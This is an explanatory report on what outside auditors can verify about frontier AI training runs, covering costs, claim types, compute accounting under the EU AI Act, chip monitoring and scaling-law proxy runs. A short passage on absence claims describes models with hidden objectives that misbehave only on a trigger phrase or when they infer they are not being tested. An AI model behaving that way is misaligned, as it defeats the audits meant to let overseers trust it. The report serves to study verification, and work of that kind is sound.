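# What an outside auditor can replicate about a frontier AI training run

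## What a frontier training run is and why it is not repeated

A frontier AI model is a neural network near the limit of what developers can build at the time. In 2026 the best-known ones are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A training run is the whole computation that produces such a model. It occupies a large cluster of chips for months, and afterwards the developer makes claims about how much computing it used, which data the model was and was not trained on, and what safety training the model received.

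An outside auditor checks such claims on someone else's behalf, and demand for auditors is growing as companies sign commitments with the White House and the EU's AI Act takes effect. An auditor can't realistically repeat a frontier training run, because of its price and other obstacles, even though repetition is the natural way to check a reported experiment.

### How a run proceeds

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, improves the predictions by repeating the same steps many times. The training software runs the model on a batch of text and scores each prediction against the token that came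 next. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats, and lower scores are better. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

The average score is the loss, and lower is better. Developers often quote its exponential, the perplexity. A loss of 2 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

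After scoring a batch, the software calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. The optimizers developers use for large models also keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and use them to scale the adjustments. Processing one batch and adjusting all the weights once makes one step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more.

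The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point. Chips in a large cluster fail often, and without checkpoints a failure could erase weeks of training. To resume properly, the developer also needs the optimizer's running averages. A checkpoint without them is enough for testing the partly trained model, but training that continues from it will diverge from the original run. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints.

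Post-training follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer continues much the same procedure on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and the optimizer shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. Kaplan explains that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so an auditor who has confirmed that loss to three decimal places still knows almost nothing about the safety training.

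### What a run leaves behind

A finished run leaves material from which an auditor could, in principle, reconstruct what happened. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the core of this material a training transcript. It consists of the data, the code and settings, and the intermediate checkpoints, which developers of large models already save routinely. An auditor could also use the run's logs and rollouts.

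| Item | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | The developer's staff; anyone, if the developer publishes them. Customers of a closed model only send it queries |
| Checkpoints | Earlier versions of the weights, usually with the optimizer's state | The developer's staff; the public only for some research models |
| Training data and its order | The text itself and the sequence in which the run used it | The developer's staff; outsiders usually get a general description |
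| Code and settings | The training program, batch size, size of adjustments, random seeds | The developer's staff; in part the public, for some open models |
| Logs | Loss at each step, chip use, failures and restarts | The developer's staff |
| Rollouts | Attempts during reinforcement learning, with their scores | The developer's staff |

Labs have begun to disclose a little more about their training runs. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan, who holds the same post at Anthropic, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. These curves show the trend from one model to the next, but they don't give an auditor the step-by-step log of a single run.

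Some outsiders see more than the public does. The evaluation group METR had what it calls high access for a study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take part of the assessment on trust, as they would with any audit that rests on private records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

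### The example run and its price

A hypothetical run with round numbers makes the costs easier to compare. It trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 1 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The run takes 1 million steps, each with a batch of 80 million tokens, and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,000 checkpoints.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Running a dense model forward over one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out the gradients takes about twice that, another 4. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

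compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 1e12 × 80e12 = 4.8e26 FLOP

(The notation 4.8e26 means 4.8 times 10 to the power of 26.) To turn this into chip time, take Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. No real run reaches the peak, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of peak, a good figure for a large run, one chip does this much in an hour:

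9.89e14 × 0.40 × 3,600 = about 1.42e18 FLOP

Dividing 4.8e26 by that gives about 337 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $674 million. The smaller units follow by division:

| | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 80 trillion | 4.8e26 | 337 million | $674 million | 140 days |
| One segment | 80 billion | 4.8e23 | 337,000 | $674,000 | 3.4 hours |
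| One step | 80 million | 4.8e20 | 337 | $674 | 12 seconds |

These are rental prices for pretraining alone, and they are sensitive to the assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same conversion to estimate what two Chinese companies spent, but they assume utilization of 15% to 35% of peak and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those values, the example run would cost between about $580 million and $2.7 billion. Their utilization range is low partly because it describes the H800, which has the same peak as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. Post-training would add to the total, and each FLOP of it costs more. Denain and Wu assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning because much of that work is generating text.

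### How the example compares with real runs

The example run is about as large as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, listed Grok 4 in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times count from October 2026 of nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations for GPT-6 Astra, roughly double the Grok 4 figure. A run of that size would cost about $1.4 billion at the example's rates. OpenAI presumably paid less per FLOP, since chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

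Many frontier models are much smaller. In early December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. At the example's rates, 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

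For a closed model, the public knows even the total training compute only roughly. When a developer publishes the parameter count and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the duration of the run, Epoch AI calculates compute from these figures. When the developer doesn't publish them, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0e24.

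Dollar figures vary more, largely because people count different things. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That figure spreads the purchase price of the hardware over the run and adds the cost of energy. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, puts the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion in 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. He gives no breakdown there, and the figure looks more like the cost of a whole research programme than of one run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going on the final runs behind all its released models.

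Frontier runs also get more expensive each year, so a fixed audit budget covers a shrinking fraction of one. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, the example run's counterpart one year later would cost about $2.4 billion.

### Why money is not the only obstacle

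It would be absurd for a government to repeat every training run because, as Choi and colleagues note, it would spend as much on compute as all the developers combined. But a government could afford $674 million to repeat the run for one important model, and could certainly afford $140 million.

The result would still be hard to interpret. Two ordinary runs with the same data, code and settings do not end in the same weights, because tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its sums build up during training. The auditor would get a model with about the same loss and similar abilities, but could not check its weights against the original's one by one. A close match would show that the stated recipe can produce such a model, but not that the developer followed it. If the developer had added 8 million tokens of undisclosed text to the example run, one part in ten million, a rerun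 without them would almost certainly reach the same loss. A poor match would also be ambiguous unless the auditor knew how much faithful reruns of the same recipe differ, and finding that out takes more reruns. Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder still, because the model generates its own training material, so once two runs diverge they no longer learn from the same data.

A rerun also needs the full training data in the right order, the code, and a record of every restart and mid-run change of settings. Developers guard this information most closely, because an auditor who had enough of it to repeat the run would have everything a competitor wants. If final runs take only about a tenth of research compute, most of the money goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns that from the leader could replicate the results for a fraction of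 the original cost.

The auditor would also need somewhere to run it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026). The example run would take 38 years on 1,000 H100s, which is a generous assumption for an outside auditor. On 100,000 H100s it would take 140 days, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could in theory finish in under ten days. But it belongs to the company behind Grok, and few of that company's rivals would agree to send their data and code there.

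Auditors therefore work with substitutes. In a proxy run, the auditor trains a much smaller model on the stated recipe and extrapolates from its results to the large one. Structured access lets the auditor test the finished model, or consult records about it, on the developer's terms and without taking a copy. With checkpoint access, the auditor compares versions of the model saved at different points in training to see how it changed. In a partial replay, the auditor reruns a few segments of training from their starting checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's records. Each segment costs $674,000 to replay in the example run.

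## Turning a developer's statements into checkable claims

None of these substitutes can check every statement a developer might make. For instance, replaying a segment can reveal that the developer changed the training settings, but it can't show whether the finished model is dangerous. So before spending anything, an auditor has to work out what kind of claim each statement is and what finding would prove it wrong.

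### Eight kinds of claim

Most statements about a training run fall into one of the kinds below.

| Kind of claim | What the developer of the example run might write | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | "Pretraining took 4.8e26 FLOP" | Chip records of far more work |
| Data included | "We trained on the full licensed archive of a newspaper" | Missing articles in the training files |
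| Data excluded | "The data held no questions from the tests we report" | One such question in the files |
| Procedure followed | "We used these settings from the first step to the last" | A replayed segment that ends in clearly different weights |
| Abilities reached | "The model solves 70% of these programming tasks" | A score of 55% when the auditor runs the same tasks |
| Cause and effect | "Our filtering removed the model's knowledge of virology" | An unfiltered model that knows no more |
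| Identity | "Customers use the same model that the auditor tested" | Different weights on the developer's servers |
| Absence | "The model has no hidden objective", "We made no undisclosed run" | One hidden objective, or one such run |

Different kinds of claims require different evidence. Querying the finished model may be enough to check a claim about an ability. Checking a claim about data usually requires the files themselves, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) advises lawmakers not to demand data disclosures that nobody can yet verify unless they also set up a process for verifying them. To check a claim that a change in training caused an effect, the auditor needs a second model trained the same way except for that change. Training it at full scale would cost another $674 million, so in practice the comparison has to use small models.

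Identity claims matter because an audit of one model doesn't help people who are using another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a possible remedy. The auditor tests the model inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which program they ran. The enclaves then issue a certificate for the system tested, and the auditor files it in a public registry. Customers could then check that the answers they receive come from that system.

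### Why absence is so hard to show

An auditor can refute a claim that something is absent by finding a single counterexample. Confirming the claim requires searching everywhere the thing could be, which is possible only if the list of places is short enough to finish. For example, an auditor can confirm that a text was not in the training data, because a program can search 80 trillion tokens from end to end, provided that the developer hands over the real files.

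No such list exists for a hidden objective, a goal that the developer didn't intend and that doesn't show in the model's ordinary behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. If the auditor tries a million prompts and the model behaves well every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 prompts in a million. If users send a billion prompts a day, that still allows for up to 3,000 bad responses daily. The figure holds only if users' prompts resemble the auditor's. It doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, or only when it infers that it isn't being tested.

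Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Position*, argue that government rules adopted between 2019 and early 2026 call for reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. The usual methods are test questions and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Both reveal only the model's outputs, so Seth and Sankarapu conclude that neither can verify what it represents internally. They are right that these methods can't prove hidden objectives are absent, but a long series of clean tests still makes some of them less likely, particularly clumsy ones.

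An undisclosed training run is easier to check for, because training needs chips and chips are physical objects. If an auditor knew of every large cluster and could account for what each chip did in each hour, they could rule out a hidden run. Nobody can do this today, but the task is finite, and most proposals for monitoring chips rest on the idea of this kind of accounting.

### How close a match to demand

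When an auditor repeats something the developer did, such as a test or a segment of training, the new result has to agree with the developer's. How closely they must agree depends on the claim, and the auditor should decide this beforehand. There are four useful grades of agreement.

The strictest grade requires every bit to match. The example model has 1 trillion weights at 16 bits each, so 16 trillion bits must agree. Checking this takes little compute, because each side can compute a hash of its file, a short string that changes completely if any bit changes, and the two sides then compare hashes. This grade suits identity claims, since a copy should match the original exactly. It is usually too strict for repeated training, because rounding differences make the results diverge even when training is repeated faithfully.

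When training is repeated, an auditor can check that the distance between the original and repeated weights is below a limit, instead of requiring an exact match. To set the limit, the auditor needs to know how far apart the weights from honest repeats end up, preferably on the same kinds of chips. A generous limit protects honest developers from false accusations, but it also lets dishonest ones make small changes undetected.

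The third grade requires the same measured behaviour, for example a loss within 0.005 nats or a test score within 2 percentage points. It suits claims about a model's abilities but not claims about how the model was trained, since two models with entirely different weights can meet it.

The loosest grade requires only that the auditor reach the same conclusion as the developer. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at a hazardous task more than 20% of the time, and reports a rate of 12%. The auditor writes a new version of the test and gets 15%. The results differ by more than a tolerance of 2 points, but both are below the 20% threshold. That may be all a regulator needs to know to decide whether the safeguards are due. If the auditor had got 19%, with an uncertainty of 3 points either way, the conclusion would be open because the true rate could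 be above 20%.

Agreement at a stricter grade usually implies agreement at the looser ones. However, identical weights can behave differently if the developer changes the system prompt or the output filters. An identity claim about a product should cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights.

### From a vague sentence to a pass/fail rule

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) assesses whether an outsider could validate 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using the information released with each claim. Under its six-field rubric, only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to what the evaluation relied on.

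The study is a proof of concept with a small sample, so 21% shouldn't be read as a precise rate for the industry, and it doesn't mean that the other 79% of the claims were false. The list of causes is more useful to an auditor. A developer can grant access privately, which would make some of the claims checkable, but even an auditor with full access can't check a claim that is too ambiguous to have a definite meaning.

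A larger study had similar results. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported. The two studies used different scales and documents, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% means little. But the weak support for safety claims fits what Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call an "evidential inversion": the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers withhold the material that outsiders would need.

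To see what a better claim looks like, take an invented but typical sentence: "We carefully filtered hazardous biology out of our training data, so the model is safe to release." It contains a procedure (the filtering), an exclusion (no hazardous biology), a cause and effect ("so") and a sweeping absence (no serious danger). Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Here the developer has named no test at all. The exclusion is the easiest part to repair:

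> The pretraining data consists of the files whose hashes we published on 1 March. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents in them contain hazardous biology, as the attached guide defines it. The auditor will draw 30,000 documents at random, and two biologists will apply the guide to each. The claim fails if they agree that any document is hazardous, and passes otherwise.

If exactly 1 document in 10,000 were hazardous, a random sample of 30,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 30,000), so a developer who misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, an honest developer whose data is ten times cleaner than promised would still fail about a quarter of the time. A larger sample with a few permitted hits would be fairer, but the biologists would have to read more documents.

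The rewritten claim is also much weaker than it may look. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the example run's data contains 80 billion documents, and 1 in 10,000 is 8 million. Passing the check wouldn't show that the developer trained on these files and no others, which is a separate claim about procedure. It also has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

A careless reader could take the pass as support for the developer's original sentence. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue more broadly in *Don't Trust the Process* that existing technical verification methods rest on systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much. An auditor can reduce the risk of misreading by publishing the rule next to the result and listing the parts of the original sentence that remain unchecked.

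### The compute figure as a first check

Compute is a good place to start, since the claim is already a number and an auditor can reach it by two routes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both. One starts from the model and is the familiar 6 × parameters × tokens, which gave 4.8e26 FLOP for the example run. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the auditor should count only the ones in use.) The other starts from the hardware:

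compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Suppose the developer reports 100,000 H100s running for 140 days. That is 336 million GPU-hours. At peak speed the cluster could have done at most 1.2e27 FLOP, and at 40% utilization it would have done 4.8e26.

This check is good at catching impossible or implausible claims. If the developer had reported 30,000 chips for the same 140 days, the chips would have needed to run at 134% of their peak. If it had reported only 1e25 FLOP on 100,000 chips, utilization would have been under 1%, and the auditor would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

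It is much worse at excluding extra work. The auditor can check the number of chips against purchase records, the time against logs and the peak speed against the manufacturer's specifications, but utilization depends on how well the developer's engineers did their job. If they did it better than they admit, the same chips had capacity to spare:

| True utilization | Work done by 100,000 H100s in 140 days | Left over after the declared 4.8e26 FLOP | Left over as a multiple of 1e25 FLOP |
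|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8e26 | none | 0 |
| 41% | 4.9e26 | 1e25 | 1 |
| 45% | 5.4e26 | 6e25 | 6 |
| 55% | 6.6e26 | 1.8e26 | 18 |

The last column uses 1e25 FLOP because EU law presumes that a model trained with more than this has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. At 55% utilization, the developer could have trained 18 more models with 1e25 FLOP each, or one much larger model, without contradicting any figure it gave the auditor. To rule out even one extra 1e25 FLOP model, the auditor would have to know utilization to within about 0.8 percentage points. Small errors in the dates also matter because the cluster performs 1e25 FLOP in about three days.

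Two technical details widen the margin. First, chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. The H100's peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, and Denain and Wu used 1.513e15 for one model that its developer had trained with 8-bit numbers. At that speed and 40% utilization, the example's cluster would have done 7.3e26 FLOP. Second, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the software recalculates everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token, but the formula counts only 6. A counter on the chips would then register 53% utilization for a run that the developer had honestly reported at 40%. An auditor couldn't tell from that number alone whether the extra operations came from recalculation or from training something else.

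### Which compute the law counts

The legal figure isn't quite the same as either estimate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 1e25 FLOP, or will pass it, has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that the model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk, which brings duties such as model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A lower figure, 1e23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example run, that would be 1.6e26 FLOP, 16 times the systemic-risk threshold.

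For the 1e25 threshold, developers add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and generating synthetic training text, unless that text is public. The European Commission also includes compute used to generate text that is later discarded, so a developer that produces 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

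This can change the total substantially. Suppose that 8 trillion of the example run's 80 trillion tokens were synthetic, and that the developer generated them with a model of the same size and kept one in ten of the tokens it produced. The model would have generated 80 trillion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter each, or 1.6e26 FLOP. The legal total would be 6.4e26 FLOP, a third more than the simple formula gives.

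The Commission leaves out several other things:

- evaluations and red-teaming
- training a reward model (a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning)
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory
- exploratory research, if its only product is what the staff learned from it
- training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from

The last exclusion lets a developer report little compute for a small model that has inherited much of a large model's ability. The developer must still count the text that the large model generated for the small one.

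Developers may choose their own estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For the example run, 30% is 1.4e26 FLOP, or 14 times the 1e25 threshold. That hardly matters for deciding whether the run exceeded the threshold, because it used 48 times that amount. The tolerance matters more to an auditor who wants to use the reported figure as evidence that the developer ran nothing else.

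The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the duties for the largest models on schedule. The threshold of 1e25 FLOP is becoming outdated. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by mid-2025 and couldn't rule out another 22. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments.

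### The research around the final run

An auditor who confirms the compute of the final run has checked only a small part of what the developer's chips were doing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed their spending. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does.

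Outsiders have been able to examine the developer's own records for one model, Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) logs of 3,534 training runs for *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the compute in those logs. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and the experiments and safety analyses for the published paper 11%. The ratio of total compute to final-training compute depended on how new the work was. It was about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly conventional text model and about 40 for the novel speech model.

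If OpenAI's 9.6% applied to the developer of the example run, it would have spent about $7 billion on research compute, including $674 million on the final run. At the same rates, a hidden run of 1e25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, or one five-hundredth of the total, and would be easy to lose among the failed experiments. In the Moshi logs, however, compute was very unevenly spread. About 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of it, so an auditor could cover most of the work by examining fewer than 500 of the 3,534 runs. The auditor would need a complete list of runs to do this, which only the developer can supply.

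Such a run could fall under the AI Act even if the model were never released to the public. The Commission's definition of placing a model on the market includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house.

### What chip monitoring would add

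To find runs that aren't on the developer's list, an auditor needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes getting it from the chips. During training, each chip holds a portion of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, built-in software on the chip would copy that portion to the developer's storage and save a hash of it for inspectors. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

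Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the record of a training run that leads to the hashed weights, and the auditor would test whether the record is genuine. A hash that fits no declared run is evidence of an undeclared one. Inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory onward, because otherwise a developer could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

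The number of inspections is manageable. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspecting 771 chips a year would catch a run on the scale of 1e25 FLOP with 90% probability. To do that much work within 30 days, the owner would need at least 3.8% of its chips, even at peak speed. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of the chips involved will hold at least one incriminating hash by the end of the 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and about 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip. However, the guarantee is for runs of twice the limit, since copies from the first half look just like those of a permitted run. The number of inspections grows with the stock of chips, to about 77,000 a year for 10 million H100s.

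Shavit offers this as a design with open problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The same chips run other heavy calculations, such as climate models. There is no simple way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Until somebody solves that problem, the monitoring can support only the narrower claim that no forbidden run took place on the monitored chips.

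*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes chip logs in a larger verification scheme. Inspectors would check separately that declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they would have to account for the chips in known data centres and look for hidden data centres. Besides chip logs, Baker and colleagues consider devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. An auditor could use power readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did in total and compare that with the declared work.

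This would address the gap that the compute check leaves, but it depends on the same unknown. To convert power into FLOP, the auditor has to know how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. They expect developers to be able to get around both the on-chip and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 meeting on verifying AI development at which sensors were still a research topic.

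Some of their other suggestions need no new technology. Auditors could interview staff, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Keeping a run of 1.8e26 FLOP secret would probably require many engineers to stay silent. How well these methods work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

All of this also assumes that large runs happen in large data centres. A developer who spread training over many small sites would be harder to watch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists a workshop paper on how serious that threat is and how governments could respond.

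## Predicting the loss from small training runs

From chip records, an auditor can work out roughly how much computing a developer did, but not whether the stated recipe leads to the stated result. For that, the auditor has to train something. Small proxy runs are affordable, and their losses fall in a regular pattern as the models and the amount of data grow, so the auditor can extend the pattern to the size of the real run. The procedure has six steps:

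1. Obtain the recipe, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a sample of the training data.
2. Train a ladder of small models, each several times larger than the one below.
3. Tune the training settings at each size.
4. Fit a formula to the final losses.
5. Put the size of the full run into the formula to get a forecast.
6. Compare the forecast with the loss the developer reported.

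Developers also use small runs to predict the loss before they commit to a large one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for pretraining decisions, which the company used for a model with 1 trillion total parameters. An auditor can therefore ask for the developer's series of small runs and repeat a few of them, which takes less compute than building a new series.

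### What the developer has to disclose

The auditor needs the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. The auditor also needs the developer's rule for changing these settings with model size. The example run uses batches of 80 million tokens, which would give a small model trained on 80 billion tokens only 1,000 steps.

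Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that the final loss gets noticeably worse if the schedule is set for a run more than 25% longer than the real one. An auditor therefore can't save money by using the loss halfway through a long run as the final loss of a run half as long. Kaplan and colleagues used mid-run losses this way in a 2020 study, and Hoffmann and colleagues think this is partly why Kaplan's group recommended too little training data.

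The public card for Marin Community's model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* shows roughly what full disclosure involves. It lists the layers, the vocabulary, the optimizer, the learning rate schedule and the constants in the rule that adjusts the learning rate. It also points to code that rebuilds the training mixture from public sources. Commercial developers disclose far less. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that these developers routinely keep even the parameter count secret.

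The data sample has to follow the same mixture as the full run. Several studies cited by König and colleagues have found that a scaling law for model and data size holds only while the composition of the data stays the same. If the developer trained on some of the text more than once, the ladder should repeat it too. The sample also has to be large. A rung with a thousandth of the example run's compute needs about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 3% of the whole dataset. A developer who won't hand over that much text could let the auditor train on the developer's machines, but then the auditor has to trust those machines.

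Finally, the developer must specify the text on which it measured the reported loss. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens each carry more information and so are harder to predict.

### What the ladder costs

The example run has 80 tokens for each parameter. With the same ratio on every rung, and the same price per FLOP, a ladder might look like this:

| Share of the example run's compute | Parameters | Tokens | One run | 256 runs |
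|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | $674,000 | $173 million |
| 1/10,000 | 10 billion | 800 billion | $67,400 | $17 million |
| 1/100,000 | 3.2 billion | 253 billion | $6,740 | $1.7 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 billion | 80 billion | $674 | $173,000 |
| 1/10,000,000 | 316 million | 25 billion | $67 | $17,000 |

One run on each rung costs about $749,000 in total, and the top rung accounts for 90% of that. The last column matters because the auditor has to tune the settings, which can require training the same model hundreds of times.

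If the ratio of data to model size is the same in every small run, the two grow together, so the auditor can't tell which of them lowered the loss. That is acceptable for predicting the loss of the run as described. To predict the loss with less data, the auditor has to vary the ratio, as Hoffmann and colleagues did by training each model size on several amounts of text. Repeating the largest of the small runs on half the tokens would add $337,000 to the cost.

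### The formula and how to fit it

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find the best balance between model size and data. They used the answer to build a model called Chinchilla, and people often call the formula by that name:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The auditor knows N, D and L for every small run and has to find the five constants E, A, B, a and b.

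A computer fits the constants by starting from a guess, calculating the loss the formula gives for each run, and repeatedly adjusting the constants to reduce the errors. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that a 1% error counts the same at any loss. They scored the differences with the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because the search can stop at constants that aren't the best fit, they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

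Before relying on the formula, the auditor should test it on runs that were not used to fit it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some sizes out of the fit and repeating runs with different random seeds. If the errors drift steadily from small runs to large ones, the curve is bending and the forecast will probably be wrong.

### Why small models need so much tuning

An auditor may be tempted to use only tiny models, because they take so little compute to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to results from models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested those formulas on models of up to 268 million. At each size they trained with many random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate.

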